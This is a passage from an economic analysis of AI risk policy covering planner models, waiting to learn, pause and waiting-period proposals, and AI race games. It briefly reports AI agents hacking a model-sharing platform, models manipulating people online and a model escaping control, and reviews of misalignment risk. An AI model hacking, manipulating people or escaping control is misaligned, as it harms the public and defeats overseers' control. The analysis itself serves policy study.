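Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the dangerous period. The best level of spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

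These shares appear too high by Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of an $85,000 income for ten years costs each person about $134,000. This spending lowers their risk of death by about a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model's periods last ten years, but its condition for the best share seems to compare the benefit with only one year of lost consumption.

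Counting all ten years changes the best share for safety spending to zero in the main case, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. The best share would be 15.8% if the risk were 10%, and 8.3% if it were 5%.

The case for heavy spending therefore depends on either a risk above the 1% that Jones calls conservative or concern for future people. A larger risk is plausible. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though some of that risk may lie more than ten years away. At a risk of 1%, a planner who also values one future generation should spend about 2.7% of GDP a year, even when all ten years count.

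How much each dollar of safety research reduces the hazard is just as important, and Gan points out that nobody has measured it. In Gan's scenario, safety research must cut the final model's danger by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings, to keep risk under a monthly ceiling. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months. If research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, longer than Gan's 30-month deadline.

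### Safe growth and future people

The first model's most generous assumption towards AI is that consumption stands still without it. Suppose instead that the economy would grow by 2% a year anyway, and that the growth and the risk from AI build up over time. Let *ρ* (rho) be the discount rate. With logarithmic utility, the planner should now stop when

6 + ln *c* + 0.02/*ρ* = 0.08/*δ*

Safe growth makes the planner more cautious because AI now adds only eight percentage points of growth. Extinction would also destroy future growth as well as today's consumption, and this extra loss adds 0.02/*ρ* to the left side. At a hazard of 1% and a discount rate of 2%, the planner stops when ln *c* is 1, after 10 years instead of 40, with a 9.5% chance of extinction instead of 33%. At a discount rate of 1%, the planner never starts. When *γ* is 2, the planner never starts at any discount rate below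 7%.

Future people enter these models only through the discount rate. In the original version, how much the planner cares about them doesn't affect how much risk the planner accepts, because caring more raises the value of higher consumption and the loss from extinction in the same proportion. If the economy would also grow safely without AI, a planner who cares more about future people is more cautious, because they would be fairly rich anyway.

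Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that models of this kind treat stagnation as perfectly safe. If AI created a 2% annual risk of extinction but removed a 1% annual risk from other sources while it ran, the net risk from AI would be about 1% a year, and the planner with logarithmic utility in Jones's first model would run AI for decades instead of refusing it. Jones's planner can also switch the AI off and keep all the wealth it created, which would be difficult in an economy that had come to depend on AI.

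AI might also change the size of the population. harsimony thinks that AI capable of doubling lifespans could surely affect birth rates, and that AI systems might themselves count as people. If population growth rises from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk increases from 30%, as in Jones's version, to 52%. With fast enough population growth, the planner would accept almost any risk. A planner who accepted three separate gambles, each with a 30% risk, would have a 34% chance of surviving them all.

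To make the planner more cautious, harsimony values population by its logarithm, as a Kelly bettor values wealth, which lowers the acceptable risk to 36%. A still more risk-averse formula lowers it to 8%. The published estimates of AI risk that harsimony lists have a median of 25%, so a planner who believed that figure would go ahead under the logarithmic formula but not under the more risk-averse one.

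But much of the gap between 36% and 8% may come from the starting population rather than the extra risk aversion. harsimony simplifies the algebra in the logarithmic formula by setting the starting population to 1, whose logarithm is 0. This affects the acceptable risk because the formula multiplies the utility of population by the utility of consumption. With 8 billion people, a *γ* of 2 and a discount rate of 3%, the formula gives an acceptable risk of about 10%.

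### Whose planner?

Jones's planner acts for everyone and shares the gains equally, but a national government does neither. Suppose a country with a tenth of the world's people keeps all the growth from its AI, while everyone bears the risk. If the country has logarithmic utility and ignores foreigners, its calculation is the same as before, and at a hazard of 1% it should run the AI for 40 years. A world planner would count only a tenth of the growth per person. If people everywhere started with the same consumption, that planner would run the AI only if the hazard was below about 0.17% a year. The same arithmetic applies within a country if a tenth of its citizens get all the gains.

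Poorer countries also have more reason to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. When *γ* is 2, a year of life in a country with half of American consumption is worth only 2.5 years of consumption. At a hazard of 2%, the United States should refuse to run the AI, but the poorer country should run it for about five years and accept a 10% chance of extinction, which Americans would also face.

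The people who build AI may be more willing to gamble than either government. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones warns that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. If the entrepreneurs have logarithmic utility and the public has a *γ* of 2, they would want to run the AI for 35 years longer than the public would.

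The planner has no rival either, as Currie notes in a thesis that adds a race to models like this one. A country that refuses to run AI avoids the hazard only if nobody else runs it. Jones's planner also knows *g* and *δ* from the start and chooses *T* once, whereas a real government could change its mind after seeing how the early years went.

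## Waiting to learn when mistakes cannot be undone

A government that doesn't know how dangerous AI is can sometimes learn more by waiting, which is very valuable when a mistake would be permanent.

### How poorly anyone knows the odds

The published estimates quoted earlier for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe range from 5% to 75%. A 2022 survey of AI experts, cited by Quartz, had a median of 10% for an existential disaster. These estimates are not directly comparable, because the 75%, from the AI Futures Project, assumes the fastest possible development and the surveys do not.

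Forecasts of when such AI will arrive vary just as much. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) expects that AI agents smarter than any living person could exist within a couple of years, and thinks humanity may not survive their arrival. Aschenbrenner gives a similar date, 2028, while Webster's sceptics think AGI is decades away.

Even a much smaller disagreement could change the decision, because the planner with logarithmic utility runs AI for 40 years if the hazard is 1% but does not run it at all if the hazard is 2%.

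Evaluators know more about existing models, but less than one might hope. In May, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of its own models did not adequately support the claim of "very low" risk from AI that automates research. The next report, in August, rated the risk from misaligned models "low", up from "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the systems that screen for dangerous content.

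METR then reviewed two parts of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions.

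The second review drew on much more private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A government that reads these reviews can be fairly confident about last summer's models but learns much less about next year's, because the risk was rated low mainly due to the models' limited abilities, which are rising.

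### The option value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied choices such as whether to build on wilderness. Building destroys the wilderness permanently, while waiting leaves both options open. Someone who expects to learn more should therefore be less willing to build now than the average costs and benefits suggest, even if they are risk-neutral. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that builds a factory gives up the chance to wait for better information, and should count that loss as part of the factory's cost.

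Suppose a country has a 90% chance of gaining 100 from an AI programme and a 10% chance of a ruinous loss of 500. The expected value of starting now is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so the country would start if it had to choose between now and never.

But suppose the country can wait a year and then run a test that shows for certain which outcome it would get. Waiting reduces the value of everything that follows by 5%. The country would start only if the result is good, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 100 = 85.5. The option value of waiting is the difference between this and the value of starting immediately, or 85.5 − 40 = 45.5.

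With a perfect test, waiting is better until the delay reduces the programme's value by more than 50/90, or 56%. Real tests miss some dangers and raise false alarms. In the last two rows of the table below, the test also wrongly rejects 10% of good programmes.

| Test | Delay costs 5% | Delay costs 30% | Delay costs 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 85.5 | 63.0 | 36.0 |
| Catches 60% of ruinous programmes | 58.0 | 42.7 | 24.4 |
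| Catches 20% of ruinous programmes | 39.0 | 28.7 | 16.4 |

The country should wait wherever the figure is above 40. A test that catches only a fifth of ruinous programmes does not justify even the cheapest of these delays, and no test justifies the most expensive.

Information is also worthless if it can't change the decision. Suppose two equally credible experts put the chance of ruin at 5% and 15%, and waiting would reveal only which is right. The programme is worth 70 if the first is right and 10 if the second is. The country would start either way, so it would lose 5% of the programme's value by waiting. If the experts instead say 1% and 19%, the programme is worth 94 or −14. The country would then start only if the first expert is right, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.5 × 94 = 44.7, compared with 40 for starting immediately.

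The average chance of ruin is 10% in both cases, so a country that had to decide immediately could ignore how much the experts disagreed. This matches the earlier result that uncertainty about the chance of winning does not by itself change the Kelly stake. If the country can wait and learn, wider disagreement among experts can be a reason to wait.

Waiting can also settle disagreements that come from different attitudes to risk. In the earlier gamble, with an 88% chance of tripled consumption and a 12% chance of extinction, a country with logarithmic utility accepted and one with the flatter utility curve refused. If both could learn the outcome before deciding, the first country's expected utility would rise from 6.25 to 6.97 and the second's from 6 to 6.59, so both should wait if the delay is short.

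### Why gradual adoption can be best

A country can adopt transformative AI in some sectors while waiting in others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can adopt a productive new technology at different times. The technology may cause a disaster, and some sectors using it might then be unable to switch back. Society gradually learns about the danger, and the best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and usually faster later.

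Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 30% chance of causing a disaster in any given year. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that the technology is dangerous, to 15% after one year, 4% after five and 3% after six.

Suppose a sector gains 1 a year from the technology. If disaster strikes, it has an even chance of switching back unharmed and otherwise loses 200. When the chance of danger is *μ*, its expected loss in the coming year is *μ* × 0.3 × 0.5 × 200 = 30*μ*. It should adopt once *μ* is below 1/30, which takes six years without a disaster. If the possible loss were only 20, the sector should adopt at once. If the possible loss were still 200 but the sector could switch back nine times out of ten, it should wait only one year. A government that makes AI easier to remove from hospitals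 or power grids can therefore let them adopt it sooner.

Faster technological growth can be a reason to adopt more slowly, because it also increases any permanent harm that grows with the technology's productivity. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent harm that begins at 1 a year has a present value of 1 ÷ (0.05 − 0.02) = 33 if it grows by 2% a year and 1 ÷ (0.05 − 0.04) = 100 if it grows by 4%. The possible loss triples relative to the current year's gain, so the cautious sector in the example would have to wait nine quiet years instead of six.

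In their 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman say that this result holds if the damage is proportional to the productivity gains. In the published version, they add that the damage must also be large. If AI's dangers stayed the same size while its benefits grew, faster growth would strengthen the case for adopting it.

Companies will adopt the technology too quickly if other people bear part of the damage. A single tax on its use helps but is generally not enough, because sectors differ in how much harm they could cause. Quartz describes the best policy as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on particular sectors. This policy suits uses of AI that a government can tell apart, but it helps less with a laboratory that trains a dangerous model, because the danger may begin before any sector adopts the model.

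### How long a planner would pause

Jones's models can show how long a planner should be willing to wait for better information. Suppose the planner with logarithmic utility thinks hazards of 1% and 2% a year are equally likely. If it has to decide immediately, its best plan is to run AI for about seven and a half years, which raises expected utility only from 6 to 6.04. If it could first learn the true hazard, it would run AI for 40 years at 1% and not at all at 2%, which raises expected utility to 6.35. Because acting without the answer is barely better than never running AI, the planner should be willing to wait up to 114 years for the answer at a discount rate of 2%.

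A pause can also make AI safer. In the earlier case where the economy grows by 2% a year even without AI, the planner never starts AI at a hazard of 1%, a discount rate of 2% and a risk aversion coefficient of 2. A further year of AI adds eight percentage points of growth, worth 2 units of utility at today's consumption, but risks a future worth 325 units. So the planner should refuse unless the hazard is below 2/325, or about 0.6%.

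Now let safety research reduce the hazard for as long as the pause lasts.

| Time for safety research to halve the hazard | Best pause | Yearly hazard when AI starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | About 18 years | 0.03% |
| 7 years | About 30 years | 0.05% |
| 14 years | About 50 years | 0.08% |
| 35 years | Never start | n/a |

In the second row, after about six years, starting AI becomes better than never starting it. The planner still gains by waiting much longer, because each further year makes the whole period of AI safer. In the last row, people get richer as fast as AI gets safer, so extra growth loses value as quickly as the danger shrinks, and the planner never has a good reason to start.

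These pauses depend heavily on the starting hazard, which nobody knows. If it were 0.1% and halved every seven years, the best pause would be less than half a year and would gain almost nothing. The model also leaves out several reasons to hurry. In the model, safety research stops when AI starts, although experience with running AI might improve that research. AI doesn't extend anyone's life, even though many of today's adults would die during a 30-year pause, and the planner has no rival that might use those years to get ahead.

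### What people can learn only by building

The case for waiting depends on gaining information or safety over time. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans argues that if regulators learn about AI's harms from real use, faster adoption is generally better because they discover problems sooner. On this view, a country that waits may know no more at the end of the delay than at the start.

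A small trial can then be better than either waiting or a full launch. Suppose the country can learn the outcome of the earlier programme, which had a 10% chance of ruin, only by first running it at a tenth of its full size. The trial is worth a tenth of 40, or 4. If it goes well, the country runs the other nine tenths a year later, which adds 0.95 × 0.9 × 90, or about 77, to the expected value. The total is about 81, compared with 40 for starting everything at once.

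This works only if a small trial can do only a little harm. If a trial that goes wrong causes the full loss of 500, the trial is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 500 = −41. The total then falls to 36, which is worse than going ahead without a trial. Many of AI's harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, grow with its use. The harm from losing control of a model may not, since the model might need to escape only once.

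People have already learned something about AI's dangers from real-world incidents. Benton cites hundreds of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic models that manipulated people online. Such incidents support Gans's argument as long as they remain survivable and companies change their practices afterwards. Benton expects much worse incidents if the industry does not take safety more seriously.

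Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* includes both kinds of learning. A company learns about a technology by scaling it up and as time passes, since some side effects take time to appear. Scaling up is irreversible, and the company is more eager to do it than society is because it keeps more of the gains or bears less of the harm. The government caps how far the company can scale up in each period, and changes the cap as it learns more.

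This adaptive speed limit provably gives the government the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows. The company may stay below the limit because it has seen a warning sign. Society should welcome that caution, because the company is keener than society to go ahead. With a finite number of technology levels, the limit is also the only policy with that guarantee that the government would still want to follow at every later stage. But the model has only one company, so slowing it down never helps a competitor.

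### Waiting periods and the ability to stop

Dario Amodei proposed a speed limit of this general kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026 (Amodei, 2026). He called for legislation on frontier AI that would include outside testing and a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period substantially. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

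Such a wait would slow AI by only a few months, according to median estimates from the AI Futures Project's model in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

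The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results for superintelligence, but they use the same model, so their results are not independent support. They explain that researchers would keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one in quarantine.

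Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining one extra year would require waiting about 174 days for each model. The wait would probably have to be longer, because in Gould and Bostock's results each extra day of waiting adds less delay than the one before.

Even so, a short wait could be worthwhile. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a delay of 126 days reduces the programme's value by about 1.7%. In the earlier example, a test with no false alarms would justify that delay if it caught just one in 70 ruinous programmes.

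It is less clear whether 60 to 90 days is long enough to learn anything important. METR published its more detailed review on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it assessed, so a 90-day wait would already have ended. Anthropic's classifier gap lasted eleven months. Evaluators could work faster inside the company, and Amodei also wants the law to give them roughly the same access as employees. But annawang (2026) warns in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that the problems of more capable models will be harder to find quickly, particularly problems involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents.

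That proposal would start with a wait of about 10 days and might raise it to 90. The company would file a digital fingerprint of each version of a model with an auditor, and could use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. Training could continue in the meantime, because blocking it would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing and would let them store up improvements to use all at once later.

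Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait of its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. If it takes six more generations of Claude to reach dangerous capabilities, as Häggström supposes, the waits add up to only 84 days. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping. The comparison fits if slower development doesn't make the dangers any easier to see. If tests do reveal some dangers, slowing down is useful, though 14 days is very little time for testing.

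In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to slow automated AI development. They do not ask for a slowdown now, but they want governments to have that option. They say the technical and governance tools for it do not yet exist.

During a waiting period, a government could learn whether a particular model is safe enough to help build the next one. It also needs to know whether it can detect secret training runs and check that other countries have slowed down too, which it could learn by developing the tools in the letter. In the two-period example, even a perfect test is worth nothing to a country that cannot stop the programme when the result is bad. Waiting is then worth only 0.95 × 40 = 38, less than starting at once.

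Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks the United States would need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The pause would test whether China would cooperate, which safety tests on a model cannot do.

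Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much time as they lead China. If that lead is two or three months, as Asia Society estimates, a waiting period that delays the most capable AI by 3.5 to 5 months would use up all of it unless China slowed down as well. Amodei also wants to restrain China, for example through tighter controls on chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Whether democracies can wait without losing their lead therefore depends on its size, and estimates of that differ too.

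## How a rival changes the size and timing of the bet

If a country waits to learn more about AI, a rival that doesn't wait may overtake it. This risk can push governments towards preemption, which means acting early only because a rival may act first.

### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so when *e* is 1 it considers a rival's success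 as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

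*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Adding teams lowers safety because a team that rarely wins rarely suffers from its own carelessness.

Knowing more about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster when *e* is 1 and *μ* is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
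| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak will take risks to catch up. Adding teams makes disaster more likely, except that it can make disaster less likely when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and the best of many teams is seldom weak. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

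When every team's capability is public, the level of safety the leader can choose depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* and both teams choose safety *s*. The runner-up could win by cutting its safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which would be worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore lets the leader win only if *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*, so this is the highest level of safety the leader can choose without being overtaken.

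*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) combines this kind of race with Jones's planner, who ran AI for 40 years when it brought 10% growth and a 1% yearly hazard. If the loser gets 70% of the winner's consumption, Currie calculates that a lead worth 3.6 years of AI use would let the leader stop where the planner would. But Currie's equation leaves out the extra growth a follower would get from running AI for longer. Including it raises the necessary lead to about 29 years, because near the planner's stopping point a few more years of AI bring almost enough growth to make up for the added risk.

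### Why a larger catastrophe may not deter a race

Rivalry can also make a country deploy AGI too early. In Tan's model, two risk-neutral states compete for a prize worth *V*, and whichever deploys first pays a cost *I*. The AGI is safe with probability *π* (pi). If it is safe, the follower gets a share *S* of the prize and the leader keeps the rest. If it is not, both states lose *D*. Their expected payoffs are

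Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A state that expects its rival to deploy will want to go first once the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels. This leaves (1 − 2*S*)*πV* = *I*, which gives a preemption threshold of

*V* = *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

The leader breaks even when its own payoff reaches zero. The catastrophe doesn't cancel here, so the break-even threshold is

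*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ ((1 − *S*)*π*)

Suppose *I* is 1, *π* is 0.5, *D* is 10 and the follower gets nothing. A state then deploys once the prize reaches 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, although it breaks even only at 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12. A planner who added the two states' payoffs would count the catastrophe twice, once for each state, and wait until the prize reached 11 ÷ 0.5 = 22.

| Prize | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff if the rival deploys first | Sum |
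|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| 5 | −3.5 | −5 | −8.5 |
| 12 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 22 | 5 | −5 | 0 |

Tan calls the range between the preemption and break-even thresholds the "suicide region". At a prize of 5, for example, a state expects to lose 3.5 by deploying but would lose 5 if its rival deployed first. Making the catastrophe ten times worse would raise the break-even threshold from 12 to 102 and leave the preemption threshold at 2.

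The region exists whenever the preemption threshold is below the break-even threshold. For a follower's share below one half, multiplying out gives *I*(1 − *S*) < (1 − 2*S*)(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*), which simplifies to

*D* > *IS* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)(1 − *π*))

If the follower gets nothing, any shared loss creates the region. If it gets 40% of the prize, *D* has to be above 4 in the example. Tan's paper states a different condition, which includes *V*. That condition cannot follow from comparing the two thresholds, because neither depends on *V*.

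States that think they are the safer developer have an even stronger reason to go first. If the follower gets nothing, going first is worth an extra *D* multiplied by the difference between the two states' chances of building safe AGI. Tan calls this the saviour premium. Suppose *D* is 10 and a state puts its own chance at 55% and its rival's at 50%. The premium is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, which lowers the preemption threshold from about 1.8 to 0.9. If the state puts its own chance at 60%, the premium is 1 and the threshold falls to zero, so the state would deploy even worthless AGI to stop its rival from deploying first. If *D* were 100, a difference of one percentage point would have the same effect.

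The people most worried about catastrophe may therefore be the most eager to race. Tan cites Dario Amodei's argument that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk's decision to found xAI as a corrective to other companies. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer developer, though at least one must be wrong.

### Making the leader pay or share

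Tan proposes requiring developers to post collateral before deploying AGI and to forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. Only the leader would pay, so this cost would not cancel out. In the example, the expected penalty for unsafe AGI would raise the preemption threshold from 2 to 4 with collateral of 2, and to the planner's 22 with collateral of 20, or 2*D*.

Tan accepts that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, and expects the scheme to work best against severe but survivable disasters. The scheme also needs an authority that can collect the money. A government could impose these terms on its own companies, but no authority could impose them on both the United States and China.

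The other remedy is to give the follower more of the prize, for instance through a treaty that commits the winner to share its gains.

| Follower's share | Preemption threshold | Break-even threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 12 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 15 |
| 40% | 10 | 20 |
| 45% (5/11) | 22 | 22 |

The gap closes when the follower's share is 5/11, and both thresholds then also equal the planner's. Smaller shares do much less to close it, and a 20% share widens it from 10 to 11.7 because it reduces the leader's profit more than it reduces the incentive to go first. A promise to share almost half the prize would also be hard to believe if winning gave a country lasting control, since nobody could then force that country to keep the promise.

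Tan expects even a serious AI accident to do little to slow the race, because a higher estimate of *D* does not change the preemption threshold. But an accident should also make states less confident that their AGI will be safe. If their estimate of that probability, *π*, fell from 50% to 25%, the preemption threshold would double to 4. That would restrain them somewhat, although the break-even threshold would rise much further, to 34.

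### When both sides can wait

Tan's preemption threshold assumes that one of the two states will deploy now. If both wait, neither pays for deployment or risks a catastrophe, so each has a payoff of 0 for now. Suppose each has an even chance of being first when both try to deploy. A state's best choice then depends on what its rival does.

| Prize | Best choice if the rival waits | Best choice if the rival tries to deploy |
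|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Wait | Wait |
| 2 to 12 | Wait | Try to deploy |
| Above 12 | Try to deploy | Try to deploy |

Between 12 and 22, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by deploying no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither deployed. In the suicide region, between 2 and 12, a state should deploy only if it thinks its rival is likely to deploy.

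A state may be better off waiting even if it has little confidence that its rival will wait too. At a prize of 5, trying to deploy gives −3.5 if the rival waits and −4.25 on average if the rival also tries. Waiting gives 0 if the rival waits and −5 if the rival tries. Waiting is therefore better if the rival has at least an 18% chance of waiting. At a prize of 10, that threshold rises to 67%. The size of the catastrophe also matters once both states can wait. If it were twice as bad, the threshold at a prize of 5 would fall to 8%.

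Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, where a larger catastrophe does discourage a first strike. But Tan compares a nuclear strike with peace, while comparing AGI deployment with deployment by the rival. If Tan compared AGI deployment with both sides waiting, the formula would be the same as for a nuclear strike, with a threshold of 12. Tan argues that the two cases differ because the AGI race has already begun, so each side should expect the other to keep accelerating.

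Waiting is also more attractive if safety improves over time, as Tan assumes. If seven more years of research halved the chance of catastrophe to 25%, the break-even threshold would fall from 12 to 4.7 and the planner's from 22 to 8. A state loses this option value of waiting if its rival won't wait too.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how a shared risk can make restraint stable. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance *x*, less than one half, of being first. If either accelerates, the shared risk lowers both countries' expected payoffs by *c*. Accelerating alone raises a country's expected share of the rewards by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is greater than *c*, the countries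 face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, neither country has a reason to accelerate as long as the other does not.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 30%, so the gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 80 = 16.

| Country's choice | Rival keeps a normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pace, shared cost 10 | 60 | 34 |
| Accelerate, shared cost 10 | 66 | 50 |
| Normal pace, shared cost 20 | 60 | 24 |
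| Accelerate, shared cost 20 | 56 | 40 |

At a loss of 20, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same. The model makes restraint easier to sustain by assuming that both countries suffer the loss if either accelerates, even when the slower, more careful country reaches AGI first. If they suffered it only when the accelerating country got there first, the loss would have to exceed about 23, instead of 16, for mutual restraint to be stable.

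The threat of retaliation can keep both countries at a normal pace even when the cost is only 10. Suppose the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and once either accelerates, both do so permanently. For simplicity, assume their income before AGI doesn't depend on their choices. A country that cheats gains 16 if AGI arrives in that round, but loses 10 no matter when AGI arrives. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of AGI in that round is above 10/16, or 62.5%, so an agreement becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer.

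Retaliation also requires each country to detect cheating in time. Tan agrees that monitoring would calm a race while both sides were far from AGI, but warns that it could set off a final sprint when a country saw that its rival was close. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that knowing everyone's capability raises the risk. Inspectors might therefore do better to check whether each country is following the agreed safety rules without revealing exactly how capable its AI is.

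*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, makes a similar argument. If the other side has paused, building superintelligence is a bad bet when the chance of losing control of it is above *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from losing control. This threshold is 50% if *W* and *D* are equal, and 10% if *D* is nine times *W*. The harm from losing the race does not affect it. At Amodei's estimates of 10–25% for the chance of losing control, mutual restraint could be stable if *D* were roughly three to nine times *W*. One reader replied that winning might be worth far more to leaders who expected superintelligence to save them from dying of old age.

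Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call a race between two governments to build superintelligence a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing for it would also raise the risk of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. If they are right, governments that stress the high stakes are also giving a reason to cooperate. Each government would still find it hard to trust the other enough to stop first.

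### How much time the American lead buys

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, estimated in October that the United States was about six months ahead of China, a figure based on expert judgement rather than measurement. At the same event, Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition, agreed that American frontier models were ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports both views. Asia Society estimated the lead at two to three months.

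Sullivan attributes the lead mainly to chips. He says China makes only about 4% as many as Nvidia, but smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%. The advantage may not last. Goertzel cites a Morgan Stanley projection that China will be about 85% self-sufficient in AI chips by 2030, up from just over 40% this year.

The formula from Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much safety such a lead allows. Suppose full safety precautions would delay the leader by a year, and partial precautions would add safety in proportion to the delay they cause. The table gives the highest chance of safe AI the leader could achieve without losing first place.

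| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 50% |
| 6 months | 50% | 100% |

Halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. A national lead may help less than it appears to, because an American laboratory's closest competitor is often another American laboratory. At an enmity of 1, a one-month lead would allow a company only an 8% chance of safe AI, however far behind China was. The United States could use its national lead for safety only if its companies slowed down together.

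Sullivan did not think China was ready for an agreement to slow frontier AI, but expected the two countries to negotiate eventually.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States that cannot trust each other might rely on threats instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country racing for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with methods that could range from cyberattacks on training runs to strikes on data centres. Rivals would have reason to act whether they expected the country to lose control of its AI or to use it to dominate them. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that the leading AI powers are already in it.

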